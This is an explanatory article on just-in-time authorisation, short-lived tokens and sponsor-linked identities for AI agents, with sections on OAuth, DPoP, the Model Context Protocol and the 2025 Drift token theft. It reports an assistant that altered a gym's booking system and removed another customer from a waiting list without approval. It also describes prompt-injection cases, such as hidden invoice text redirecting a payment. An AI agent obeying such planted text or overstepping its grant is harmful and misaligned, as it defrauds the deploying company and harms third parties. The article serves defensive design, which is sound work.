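# Just-in-time authorisation for AI agents, and agent identities linked to human sponsors

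## What do access, identity and sponsorship mean for an AI agent?

Just-in-time authorisation limits what an AI agent can do by giving it no lasting permissions. The agent receives each permission when it needs it, for a stated task, and the permission expires automatically. A companion practice gives every agent an identity that other systems can check and links that identity to a named person, the sponsor, who is accountable for the agent. Both practices come from identity and access management, the branch of computer security that controls who can access which systems. That branch developed around employees and conventional programs, and AI agents do not closely resemble either.

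An agent here is a system that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a database query, an email account or a payment service. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries advised organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

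Paying a company's bills is an obvious job to give an agent. Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent, and a clerk asks it to pay one supplier invoice of £4,200. The agent's sponsor is the head of purchasing, who has never seen this invoice.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Before the company's payment system sends any money, it has to check whether the request really came from the purchasing agent and whether that agent may pay £4,200 to this supplier. The first check is authentication and the second is authorisation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a principal access to something. A principal is any person, organisation, agent or service whose authority counts when a system decides on access. The paper also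 describes a principal as "the unit of accountability in a computer system", which is a good part of the reason for giving an agent its own identity.

Verifying an agent's identity does not settle whether its action is authorised. A payment system can establish beyond doubt that a request comes from the purchasing agent without establishing whether anyone wanted the payment. People confuse the two steps because a single login often seems to do both.

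A credential is whatever a person or program presents as proof. Passwords are credentials, and so are API keys, the long secret strings that programs send with their requests to a service. An API key proves very little, because anyone who gets hold of it can use it, and it usually gives access to the whole service. *Back to the Future*, by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticises the practice of leaving such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An access token is a short piece of data, usually signed, that a service accepts as proof of permission. It can carry an expiry time and a scope, meaning the operations and resources that the permission covers. Like API keys, though, many tokens can be used by anyone who steals them.

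Companies usually bundle permissions into roles, so that everyone with the role "accounts payable" can see invoices and release payments. For programs, they create service accounts, which are identities that belong to software rather than to a person. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so an administrator can work out in advance what access its service account needs. Roles and service accounts normally give standing permissions, which last until someone removes them, whether or not a task is under way.

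OAuth is the common way to let one program act for a person. Suppose a travel app offers to put flights into someone's calendar. The person signs in on the calendar company's own login page and agrees to what the app wants. The calendar company's authorisation server then issues an access token to the app, which presents it whenever it writes to the calendar. The app never sees the password, and the token covers only the scope to which the person agreed. OAuth is also already the primary method for authorising agents under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). However, Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary OAuth scope such as "email.send" does not specify the recipient or the task. Similarly, a scope for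 making payments would not distinguish the £4,200 invoice from any other payment the company could make.

Many users skip all this and give the agent their own password, a practice NIST describes as already common. This works, but the payment system can't distinguish the agent from the clerk.

### Least privilege, when nobody knows the steps

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should hold only the permissions that the job requires. Nobody can predict which fault a program will have or which password will be stolen, but restricting permissions limits the damage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give two everyday examples of breaches of this principle: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

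It is hard to predict what access an agent will need for a task of any length, because the user states a goal and the agent picks the steps. A purchasing agent asked to pay an invoice might pay it at once. Or it might first compare the invoice with the purchase order, open the supplier's record, notice that the bank details have changed since March, and search old emails for the reason. The second route is more careful, but it needs access to three more systems. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that different paths to one goal can touch different resources, and that permission for one path does not necessarily cover another. The agent may discover that it needs a resource only after it has seen an intermediate result.

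Anyone who sets an agent's permissions in advance therefore has two poor options. They can allow for every sensible route, which gives the agent more access than any single route needs, or allow only for the expected route, which will stop the agent halfway through legitimate work when it needs a different one. People usually respond to such interruptions by widening the permissions. Booth and colleagues, who work at the US standards institute, asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". One way is to grant permissions during the task, as each is needed, so that the person or system deciding has more information, though they still need to decide well.

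A small case from Australia illustrates this unpredictability. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. Although the assistant completed its task, the user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. Whatever the exact mechanism, the system let one customer's assistant do something that no customer needs to do to book a class.

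NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may gain wider access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding orphaned credentials, which belong to accounts that nobody looks after. Least privilege for the agent therefore depends partly on how well the company maintains the rest of its systems.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits how much authority a program holds. A second classic problem, the confused deputy, concerns whose authority the program is using at a given moment. Hardy (1988) named it in *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts a mishap about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

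Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics for Tymshare in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging notes. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

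Nobody had broken in. The compiler had the right to write to the billing file, although the customer did not, and every check worked as designed. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters": it carried some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, and had no way to specify which to use for each file. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The engineers first added a command that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but they soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a particular file and authorises writing to it, so a customer who cannot write to the billing file has nothing to give the compiler that would let it do so.

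An agent is a deputy almost by definition, since it acts for users with access that its deployer has arranged. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an invented case in which an agent has broad write access so that it can install security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group politely asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs without having to be tricked, because its permissions allow the deletion and nothing in the system checks whether the person making the request could have done the same.

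Worse, an agent can be misled by people other than its users. A language model takes in the deployer's instructions, the clerk's request and the contents of any document the agent opens all as text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. For instance, an email-monitoring agent might open a phishing message and download malware because the message contains an instruction to do so. An attacker targeting the purchasing agent could hide an instruction in the invoice, the obvious place for it, by adding a line in tiny white type that directs the agent to send the money somewhere else.

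Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content takes effect with the human user's authority. The comparison is good, and it shows why agents are the harder case. Hardy's compiler wrote to files at a fixed number of places, and its programmers knew which authority each one should use. An agent has no such fixed set. If the model chooses which authority to invoke, text that steers the model can also steer that choice. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system should treat the model's output as a request for authorisation and let something outside the model decide.

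Zhou and Zhang make a slightly different distinction. They argue that material an agent reads may inform its decisions without granting any authority. An invoice can supply the amount due, for example, but it does not authorise the payment. The principle is surely right, but the invoice also supplies the account number, a fact that the agent needs and that a fraudster would change. A rule that made the agent ignore every command in the invoice would not stop it from using a false account number.

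### Four parties behind one agent

At least three people and a company are behind the invoice, so the phrase "the human behind the agent" wrongly implies that there is only one person.

The clerk is the delegating user, the person on whose behalf the agent carries out this task. The head of purchasing is the sponsor, who answers for the agent's purpose, access and continued existence. The owner is the person in the IT department who configures the agent and repairs it when it breaks. The company is the deploying organisation, which sets the agent up and runs it. In a firm of five, one person might fill the first three roles.

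Large organisations have reasons to separate an agent's owner from its sponsor. *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, part of the manual for Microsoft's Entra identity service, defines owners as technical administrators and sponsors as business owners accountable for the agent's purpose and lifecycle. Microsoft says this split provides oversight without excessive permissions. For example, the head of purchasing can answer for the agent without being able to reconfigure it. An agent's user is also distinct from the organisation that deploys it. Surapani and colleagues note that a user may ask for something the organisation's policy forbids, and that an organisation may give an agent tools that a particular user has no right to use. A clerk might, for instance, ask an agent for a payment above her own spending limit. If the agent can make the payment anyway,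 it becomes a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to do something its user isn't allowed to do.

Writers on the subject use these words inconsistently, which matters when they recommend "binding" an agent to a human. Surapani and colleagues write of an agent "acting for a human sponsor", which suggests that the sponsor is the clerk. NIST wants agents' credentials bound to the user or system operating the agent. Under Microsoft's definition, the sponsor is the head of purchasing. The record of the same £4,200 payment would therefore name different people under these schemes. The clerk knows why this invoice needed paying, while the head of purchasing knows why the company has a purchasing agent but may learn of the invoice only when something has gone wrong with it.

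### The same invoice, with two kinds of permission

Suppose first that the agent holds a permanent finance login. It can pay the £4,200, but it can also pay any other supplier any amount the login allows, at any time, even when no clerk has asked for a payment. If hidden white text in the invoice instructs the agent to send £40,000 to a stranger and it obeys, the payment system will process the payment because the login is valid and the operation is permitted. A thief who copies the password gets the same access and keeps it until somebody notices.

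Now suppose the agent has no finance login. When the clerk makes her request, a separate service issues a short-lived grant for one payment of £4,200 to the account the company has on file for the supplier. The agent may read the white type and try to obey it, but the payment system refuses the £40,000 because the grant does not cover it. Once the invoice is paid or the time runs out, the agent has no permission left to misuse. This protection depends on the account number in the grant coming from the company's own files. If it came from the forged invoice, the payment system would send the £4,200 to the fraudster, because the grant would authorise that payment.

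## How does just-in-time authorisation work, step by step?

When the purchasing agent has no finance login, it must get permission for the £4,200 payment during the task. The agent, an authorisation server and the payment system exchange several messages before any money moves.

### One grant from start to finish

Suppose the clerk makes her request at ten in the morning. The agent reads the invoice, looks up the supplier and decides to pay it £4,200. Looking up the supplier already needed permission. Surapani and colleagues define a tool invocation as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. They argue that a system should decide whether to authorise each invocation when it happens, instead of relying on a broad credential issued when the agent starts.

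The agent first proves its workload identity (the identity of a running program) with keys rather than a stored password. This lets the authorisation server tell the real purchasing agent from a test copy on a developer's laptop. The agent then asks for permission to perform one operation on one resource, in this case to initiate a £4,200 payment to the supplier through the payment system.

A policy decision point, the component that decides on requests, checks the request against the company's rules. The agent's name alone is a poor basis for a decision. Surapani and colleagues also include in the check the chain of principals behind the request, the operation and its target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of where the material behind the action came from. For the invoice, the rules might require that the clerk has the right to release £4,200 and an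 open task for this supplier, and that the amount matches a purchase order.

Knowing the source of content helps against prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues distinguish a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where content came from, and they would check both when deciding whether to authorise an action. In the invoice case, the first record would show that the clerk had delegated a payment. The second might show that the account number came from the invoice and not from the company's supplier register, which is a good reason to refuse.

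The decision can also depend on whether the action is reversible. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, call for stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. Payments are hard to reverse, so the company might require the clerk to confirm any payment above a certain sum. Zhou and Zhang reserve the word "approval" for such explicit confirmations and use "grant" for the authority that the user delegates for the task.

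If the request is approved, the authorisation server issues an access token, which the agent sends with the payment request. An enforcement point, which may be a gateway in front of the payment system or code inside it, checks that the token is genuine, is current and covers this particular request, then allows or blocks the payment. The enforcement point has to cover every route to making a payment, because an agent that can write directly to the payment database can bypass the check.

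The grant then expires, or someone revokes it early. Whether revocation works at once depends on how the enforcement point checks tokens. It can verify a signed token's signature and expiry time by itself, which is fast, but it then keeps accepting a revoked token until the token expires. It can instead query the authorisation server each time, which is called introspection. This adds a network call to every request, and the payment system stops working if the authorisation server does. For a token that lasts ten minutes, a company might reasonably accept the delay in revocation.

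Ending a grant may not stop what the agent has started. Suppose the payment system accepts the request at 10:04 and schedules the transfer for the next morning. The token expires at 10:10, but the transfer is still scheduled, so a clerk who notices a mistake at noon has to cancel the payment itself. Zhou and Zhang give similar cases, including a queued message whose recipient has changed and a retry that repeats an operation because nobody knows whether the first attempt worked.

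A check on each call can also miss what the call returns. A supplier's website might respond to an authorised query with a link that opens a shared folder. The company approved the query, but nobody has decided whether the agent may use the folder. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a further decision, which the system has to make when an authorised call returns a resource or principal that earlier decisions did not cover.

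### How the agent gets its first credential

The grant cycle begins with the agent proving its identity, which requires a credential. If an administrator gives the agent a password for the authorisation server, a thief can steal the password and use it to request tokens, so the company would have replaced one standing secret with another. Engineers call this the bootstrap problem, or sometimes the "secret zero" problem.

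Just-in-time systems usually separate an agent's identity, which it uses to request access, from its authority to act. Between tasks, the purchasing agent keeps a way to prove its identity. It can use this proof only to submit requests to the authorisation server, and the payment system does not accept it.

A program can prove its identity without starting from a stored password. The platform it runs on, such as a cloud provider's machine, can identify which program it started, so it can confirm the program's identity and issue it a short-lived identity document. This process is called attestation. The chain of trust starts with the platform and whoever administers it.

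Separating identity from authorisation makes a stolen identity less useful, but not harmless. A thief posing as the purchasing agent can still request payments and get whatever the rules allow that agent. If the rules approve every request from the agent below £5,000, the thief can collect a series of valid tokens for £4,999 each. The policy therefore has to require something the thief can't easily produce, such as an open task that the clerk created under her own login.

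Attackers can target the channel a platform uses to hand out credentials. Cloud machines commonly get their credentials from an internal address that only programs on the machine can reach. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how a malicious tool server could exploit this. When an agent's software first connects, the server sends it an address for information about logging in, and a malicious server can send the internal address instead. The software fetches the page, and if details of the response leak back, the attacker may obtain the machine's credentials. The guidance recommends blocking requests to internal addresses.

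When a user is present, their login can provide part of the authorisation, as it did for the travel app that wrote to a calendar. This does not help an agent that starts work at three in the morning, when no user is present.

### What the token contains

For the invoice, the authorisation server might mint a token with these fields:

- Audience: the company's payment system. The payroll system, like any other service, should refuse the token.
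- Operation: initiate a payment to the supplier's account on file. The agent cannot use the token to pay someone else or to edit the supplier's details.
- Amount limit: £4,200. An instruction to send £40,000 fails.
- Expiry: 10:10, ten minutes after issue. Anyone who finds a copy in a log the next day can do nothing with it.
- Key binding: a fingerprint of the agent's public key. A thief who copies the token also needs the matching private key.

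The listed fields don't stop the agent from presenting the token twice within ten minutes and paying the invoice twice. To prevent that, the payment system has to keep track of which grants it has already honoured, for example by recording the token's transaction number and refusing a second payment under the same number.

An ordinary OAuth scope cannot hold most of this detail. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), a standard also known as RFC 9396, adds a parameter called `authorization_details`, which holds one or more structured descriptions of what the client wants. The client is the program asking for access, here the agent. Each description must have a type, such as `payment_initiation`, which determines the other fields it may contain. The standard's main example specifies a payment's amount, currency, payee and bank account. The authorisation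 server can show these details to the user for consent and then put them in the token, so that the payment system can enforce the terms the user saw.

The authorisation server may also add details that the client did not supply. In one of the standard's examples, a client asks to read a medical record without knowing the record's number. The user selects the record while giving consent, and the server adds the record's number to the grant. Similarly, the purchasing agent could request a payment to a named supplier and leave the account number blank, and the authorisation server would fill it in from the company's register.

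Detailed requests can be hard to write and compare. The fields in one description apply in every combination, so a request for the actions "read" and "write" on the data types "contacts" and "photos" includes permission to write to the contacts. A client that wants to read contacts and write only to photos has to send two descriptions. There is also no standard way to tell which of two requests covers more, because the meaning of each field depends on the service. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave that comparison to the rules for each type of description. This is awkward for agents, which may need to pass only part of their authority to another agent.

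An agent also has to know which types a service accepts. A company that connects two programs can agree on the types in advance, but an agent may first encounter a service in the middle of a task. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft proposal from an employee of Raiffeisen Bank International, would let clients look up a description of each type and learn from an error message which details were missing.

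*Beyond OAuth* (2026) raises the more basic objection that scopes cover kinds of operation, while a user's task implies particular operations on particular values. It argues that finer scopes cannot fix this, because the right value may depend on the task or on a response from another service. Rich authorisation requests partly meet the objection because they can restrict a payment to a known payee and amount, but they have no standard way to express "pay the amount on the matching purchase order". The paper's own system, PAuth, derives its limits from the task. In tests on five groups of tasks, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. This is encouraging, though live company systems receive more unusual requests than benchmarks include.

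### Tying a token to a key

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it. Binding the invoice token to a key requires a further standard, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, or RFC 9449, published by Fett, Campbell and colleagues in 2023. It describes how a client can prove, each time it uses a token, that it holds a particular private key.

The agent first creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and a signed message proving that it holds the private key. The authorisation server ties the token to that public key. When the agent later sends its payment request, it attaches the token and a newly signed proof. The proof covers the type of web request, the address it goes to, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token (a short fingerprint calculated from it). The payment system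 checks the signature against the key named in the token. A thief who has copied only the token cannot produce a valid proof without the private key.

This protection does not stop a thief who gets inside the client. Fett and colleagues explain that malicious code running within a web application can use the application's signing key without copying it. They see no feasible defence at this level except keeping the malicious code out. Such code could also prepare proofs with future times and send them elsewhere for later use, so the standard lets a server require each proof to include a recent value that the server chose.

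Prompt injection creates much the same problem. The purchasing agent that obeys the white text in the invoice is the legitimate holder of the key, so the software around it will sign the fraudulent request just as it would a genuine one. The proof also covers only the type and address of the request, so the signature would still be valid for a payment of £40,000 to the same address. The amount limit in the token stops that payment. Key binding protects against theft, but the token also needs the operation and amount fields to guard against misuse by the rightful holder.

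Fett and colleagues preferred proof of possession to audience restrictions alone because, they report, many organisations found it prohibitively cumbersome to issue a separate token for each service. An agent that calls dozens of tools will need many such tokens, although software can request them without involving a person.

### Letting an intermediary hold the secret

In the design described so far, the agent holds the token. In the other main design, the agent never handles the credential. It describes the operation it needs to an intermediary, which holds the credential and carries out the operation.

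Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, call the common practice of putting keys and tokens inside the agent's software "authorization by exposure". Their example is a coding agent with a token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A malicious instruction in a project's documentation can steer the agent into publishing private code, and an attacker who extracts the token can keep using the account. They cite an audit that found exploitable and persistent credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 add-on skills for agents, about 3 per cent.

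The protocol has three parties. The requester is usually the agent, the authoriser is usually a person with a phone or laptop that can sign messages, and the custodian is the intermediary that holds the secret. The purchasing agent would propose an exact operation, such as a payment of £4,200 to a specified account. The clerk would review it on her own device and sign a grant containing a hash of that operation and a fresh value that prevents anyone from reusing the grant. The custodian would check the signature, use the company's payment key once and return only the result to the agent. An attacker who fully controlled the agent could propose other payments, but the clerk would have to sign each one.

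The custodian cannot decrypt its stored secrets on its own. Its disk holds the secrets, M, encrypted under a key K, as C = Enc<sub>K</sub>(M). It also keeps copies of K, each encrypted with a wrapping key W<sub>c</sub> that belongs to one of the authoriser's credentials c. When the clerk approves an operation, her device derives W<sub>c</sub> and sends it to the custodian in protected form. The custodian decrypts K, uses it to decrypt the payment key, and performs the operation. Someone who copies the disk gets only encrypted data. Registering a second phone for the clerk means adding another encrypted copy of K, without re-encrypting the store.

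Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove that the protocol satisfies six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protection against an attacker who can read the custodian's memory during an operation, requires special hardware. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each operation, not counting the time the clerk takes to get to her phone and read the request.

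In their comparison, even a detailed or key-bound token fails to solve the problem, because the agent ends up holding it. That seems right for a token the agent can use repeatedly. However, they define reusable authority as the ability to cause more than one operation, and a token that the payment system accepts only once, for a single fixed payment, would not give the agent that ability. The custodian's advantage is therefore greatest with services that cannot check such a token. Many accept only a long-lived API key, which the custodian can use on the agent's behalf without any change to the service.

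MiniScope, another research system, also uses an intermediary. According to Zhou and Zhang, it selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan, then passes the agent's requests through a proxy for the length of a session. The agent never sees a reusable credential. Yu and colleagues tie each permission to one operation, whereas MiniScope's permissions last for the whole session. This means nobody has to sign every step, but an agent that goes wrong halfway through could still send the proxy any request those permissions allow.

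Both designs place a lot of trust in the intermediary. A custodian that holds the keys to every service is an attractive target, and a faulty one could become a confused deputy, for instance by showing the clerk one payment and carrying out another. This is why Yu and colleagues require the signed description to match the executed operation.

### Older forms of temporary access

Temporary privilege is much older than AI agents. The Unix command sudo, from about 1980, lets an ordinary user run a single command with administrator rights. Companies later put shared administrator passwords in digital vaults. An employee could check out a password for a few hours, after which the vault changed it. By the mid-2010s Microsoft was selling a service that let eligible employees activate an administrator's role for a limited time after giving a reason, instead of holding the role all the time. Security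 teams call this field privileged access management, and it focused mainly on the small number of people who could damage everything.

Cloud providers extended temporary credentials to programs. Amazon began issuing them in 2011, and in 2012 it started delivering them automatically to programs on its machines. This largely solved the bootstrap problem for those programs, since nobody had to store a password on the machine. But their permissions still didn't expire. A program with the role "read customer files" receives a new credential every few hours, each with the same role.

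Key rotation has a similar limit. Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one so that a stolen copy stops working. The payroll program may get a new key every night and still have access to every salary all day. Rotation also has to replace the secret that the outside service accepts. Yu and colleagues point out that changing only the key that encrypts a stored secret leaves the secret itself unchanged, so anyone who has already stolen it can keep using it.

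Least privilege limits how much access an identity has, while just-in-time authorisation limits when it has it. An agent could receive control of the entire finance system for only ten minutes, which is just in time but far too broad, or hold permanent permission to read a single harmless file. Combining the two requires finding the smallest permission that will do the job, which is difficult. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's published tables for 517 of its programming interfaces. For each operation, Google lists a set of scopes, any one of which is enough, and leaves the choice to the developer. Two scopes may each be enough without either containing the other, in which case there is no single smallest choice. MiniScope settles such cases by giving each permission a weight and choosing the combination with the lowest total, so its answer depends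 on the weights somebody chose.

Zero standing privilege means that an identity holds no permissions between tasks. Just-in-time authorisation is a way to reach that state, but a company can use it for some permissions and leave others permanent. For example, it might require a new grant for every payment while leaving the agent with permanent access to all the company's email. Even an agent with no standing privilege can request permissions at any time, and the rules that decide which requests succeed stay in force until someone edits them. A review of what an agent can do therefore has to cover those rules as well as the agent's current permissions.

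### Scopes and step-up in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol supports part of this cycle. Its revision of 28 July 2026 was still current in September, according to *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), an article from WorkOS, a company that sells login software. The protocol's permission rules, set out in its *Authorization* (2026), are optional and apply only to tools that an agent reaches over the web. A tool that runs on the user's computer and exchanges text directly with the agent's software is supposed to take its credentials from its environment, which in practice can mean an API key in a settings file.

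An agent's software first contacts a tool server without a token. The server refuses the request and should state which scope the operation needs, for example `files:read`. The software then finds the tool server's authorisation server, sends the user there to sign in and agree, and receives a token for that one tool server. The tool server must reject any token that doesn't name it as the audience, and must not forward the agent's token to another system. According to the protocol's security guidance, forwarding would let clients bypass the tool server's controls and make it unclear from the logs who had made a request.

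If the agent later tries something its token does not cover, such as changing a file, the tool server should refuse again and name the missing scope. The agent's software can then request a new token, a procedure known in the protocol as step-up authorisation. The security guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and adding others this way when the agent first needs them.

This resembles just-in-time authorisation, but the permissions accumulate. At each step-up, the client asks for its earlier scopes plus the new ones, so an agent that has read a file, changed a file and sent a message may then hold a token that covers all three. The client repeats its earlier scopes because a server's refusal may list only the scope for the current operation, and requesting that scope alone would lose the permissions the client needs for the rest of its work. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization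 in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the July revision supports long tasks whose needs emerge along the way. It also clarifies how clients can request refresh tokens, which they exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. These keep a long task running without another login, but a refresh token that outlasts the task is a form of standing access.

The defaults are also fairly broad. If a server's first refusal does not name a scope, the client requests every scope that the server advertises. Model Context Protocol guidance justifies this by saying that a general-purpose client cannot know which scopes matter, so the authorisation server and the user should choose. It also warns that users abandon consent screens that list too many scopes, and it counts advertising every possible scope as a common mistake. For later refusals, the guidance describes a minimum approach, in which the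 server requests only what the current operation needs, but it recommends adding related scopes to reduce interruptions. Adding them reduces protection somewhat for the sake of convenience, perhaps sensibly, since people who see too many prompts tend to stop reading them.

The specification does not list rich authorisation requests or DPoP among the standards it builds on. A server can examine a request before choosing which scopes to require, but the protocol has no common format for a grant such as "one payment, to this account, of at most £4,200". A company that wants such a grant has to add the format itself or enforce the limits inside the payment system. Under the guidance, servers should not rely on the scopes in a token without making their own checks.

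Software support for step-up authorisation was incomplete before the July revision. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by engineers at the software company WunderGraph, describes a test of an official example client against a server with a separate scope for each tool. The engineers found that step-up was not the solved problem they had assumed.

Step-up also cannot establish whether the user still wants the action. In an example from WorkOS, an agent calls a tool that deletes a production database. The user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, while connecting the server, so the token is valid. Step-up never begins because no permission is missing, and the deletion goes ahead. The IETF's *OAuth Authn Challenge* (2023), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, sets out a separate OAuth mechanism for this. It lets a service reject a token because the user's login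 was too weak or too long ago, and demand a new one. According to WorkOS, the Model Context Protocol gives tool servers no standard way to require that a person confirm the deletion first.

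## How much risk does a short-lived grant remove?

In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to copy customer records from companies around the world. The tokens came from Drift, an AI chat agent made by the software firm Salesloft. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many also connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. Drift had standing permission to use those accounts, so its tokens worked even when no visitor was chatting with it. With the tokens, the attacker did not need to mislead the chat agent, so the breach is a fairly clean test of what shorter-lived tokens would have prevented.

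### What the Drift attacker did with the tokens

The attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's public security page. The attacker then got into the cloud environment where Drift ran and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens against Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, so the stolen ones worked for at least twelve days. They may have worked for much longer, since Salesloft gives no date for the theft. Okta, which sells identity software, wrote that the tokens were already months old, but it cites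 no source.

Counts of the victims differ widely. Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop, a security news site, that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". By September, The Hacker News (2025) had counted 22 companies that confirmed an impact. That figure is surely too low, because many companies never announce a breach, but some of the 700 may have lost nothing. Other services besides Salesforce were also at risk. CyberScoop reported that Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, and the attacker used tokens for one of them, an email connection, to get into a very small number of Google accounts.

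One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the attack. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and listed the kinds of records there. On 13 August the attacker studied how Cloudflare stored its support cases, then spent hours on 14 August counting records and working out how the support team operated. After a break of nearly two days, the attacker returned and counted the cases again. The export ran from 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 on 17 August, a total of 3 minutes and 22 seconds.

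If Drift's tokens had expired after five minutes, a thief who copied one on 12 August could not have used it on 13 or 17 August. But the export would have finished within the five-minute life of a single token. The attacker had a script that automated the theft for each organisation, so the days of preparation may have been mostly a precaution. An attacker in a hurry could probably have taken much the same data with one live token. An attacker who still had access to Drift's token store could also have copied each new token as it arrived.

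Limiting what a token could do and where it could be used would also have helped, even while the token was live. A chat agent has to record a visitor's enquiry, but it is hard to see why it needed to export every support case in the account. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses, so a Salesforce account that accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses would have blocked the attacker, who logged in from elsewhere. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), an alert about the breach, recommends restrictions of this kind.

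Short lifetimes would have helped most at the next step, when the attacker searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud access keys. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. Customers sometimes paste such secrets into messages asking for technical help. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. If those tokens had expired minutes after their owners pasted them, the attacker could not have used them.

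Expiry also works when nobody has noticed a theft, whereas somebody has to discover a problem before they can revoke a token. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens three days after the export from Cloudflare, and they did not notify Cloudflare until 23 August. Revocation still helped, because it ended the attacker's access through Drift.

### The arithmetic of exposure

A permanent token is open to misuse for all 8,760 hours of the year. Suppose the purchasing agent instead receives twenty five-minute grants a day on 250 working days. If the grants never overlap, they add up to 20 × 5 × 250 = 25,000 minutes, or about 417 hours, which is 4.8 per cent of the permanent token's exposure. An eight-hour token issued every working morning would be valid for 2,000 hours, or 23 per cent.

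4.8 per cent is also the chance that a thief who breaks in at a random moment finds a live token. On average, that token would have two and a half minutes left. An export as long as the one from Cloudflare takes 202 seconds, and a five-minute token has that much time left only during its first 98 seconds. The chance that a random theft yields a token with enough time left is therefore about a third of 4.8 per cent, or 1.6 per cent.

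The 4.8 per cent applies to copies of tokens that turn up in old logs, backups and support tickets, which is a common way to lose a credential but not the only one. An attacker who can wait inside the agent's system has better odds, and over one working day will see all twenty tokens while they are live.

How long a token lasts is also a poor measure of how much damage it can do. A program that makes ten calls a second can make 3,000 calls in a five-minute window. One of the attacker's queries that Larsen and colleagues published asked for up to 10,000 support cases at once. In principle, 3,000 such calls could return 30 million records, far more than most companies have.

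The same calculation for payments shows why scope matters as much as time. A thief with a five-minute token for the whole finance system could try to make 3,000 payments, which at £4,200 each would total £12.6 million. Cutting the token's life to one minute would reduce this to £2.5 million. Limiting the token to one payment of £4,200, to the supplier's account on file, would reduce it to £4,200, and that money would go to a legitimate supplier. If the payment system accepts such a token only once, its lifetime hardly affects the possible loss.

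### Stealing a token and steering an agent

Everything so far concerns a thief who copies a token and uses it elsewhere. An attacker who steers the agent, for instance through an instruction hidden in an invoice, doesn't need to copy a token. The agent requests a grant under its own identity, receives a fresh token and uses it within seconds, so a five-minute limit doesn't prevent a payment that finishes before the token expires.

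Short-lived access reduces the danger from leaked credentials, but a badly scoped agent can still send out data or call the wrong service before its token expires. NHIMG, a group that publishes advice on the identities of programs, makes this point in a short guide. The guide offers no data, but the reasoning is sound.

Short grants help against an agent steered by an attacker only if something can refuse the agent's next request. Suppose the authorisation server approves every request from the purchasing agent. An attacker steering it could then keep continuous access with 288 consecutive five-minute tokens a day. Each token would leave a log entry, but the agent's right to request access would work as a standing permission. The company could truthfully report that its agent holds no access between tasks and still be no safer from prompt injection than it was with a permanent login.

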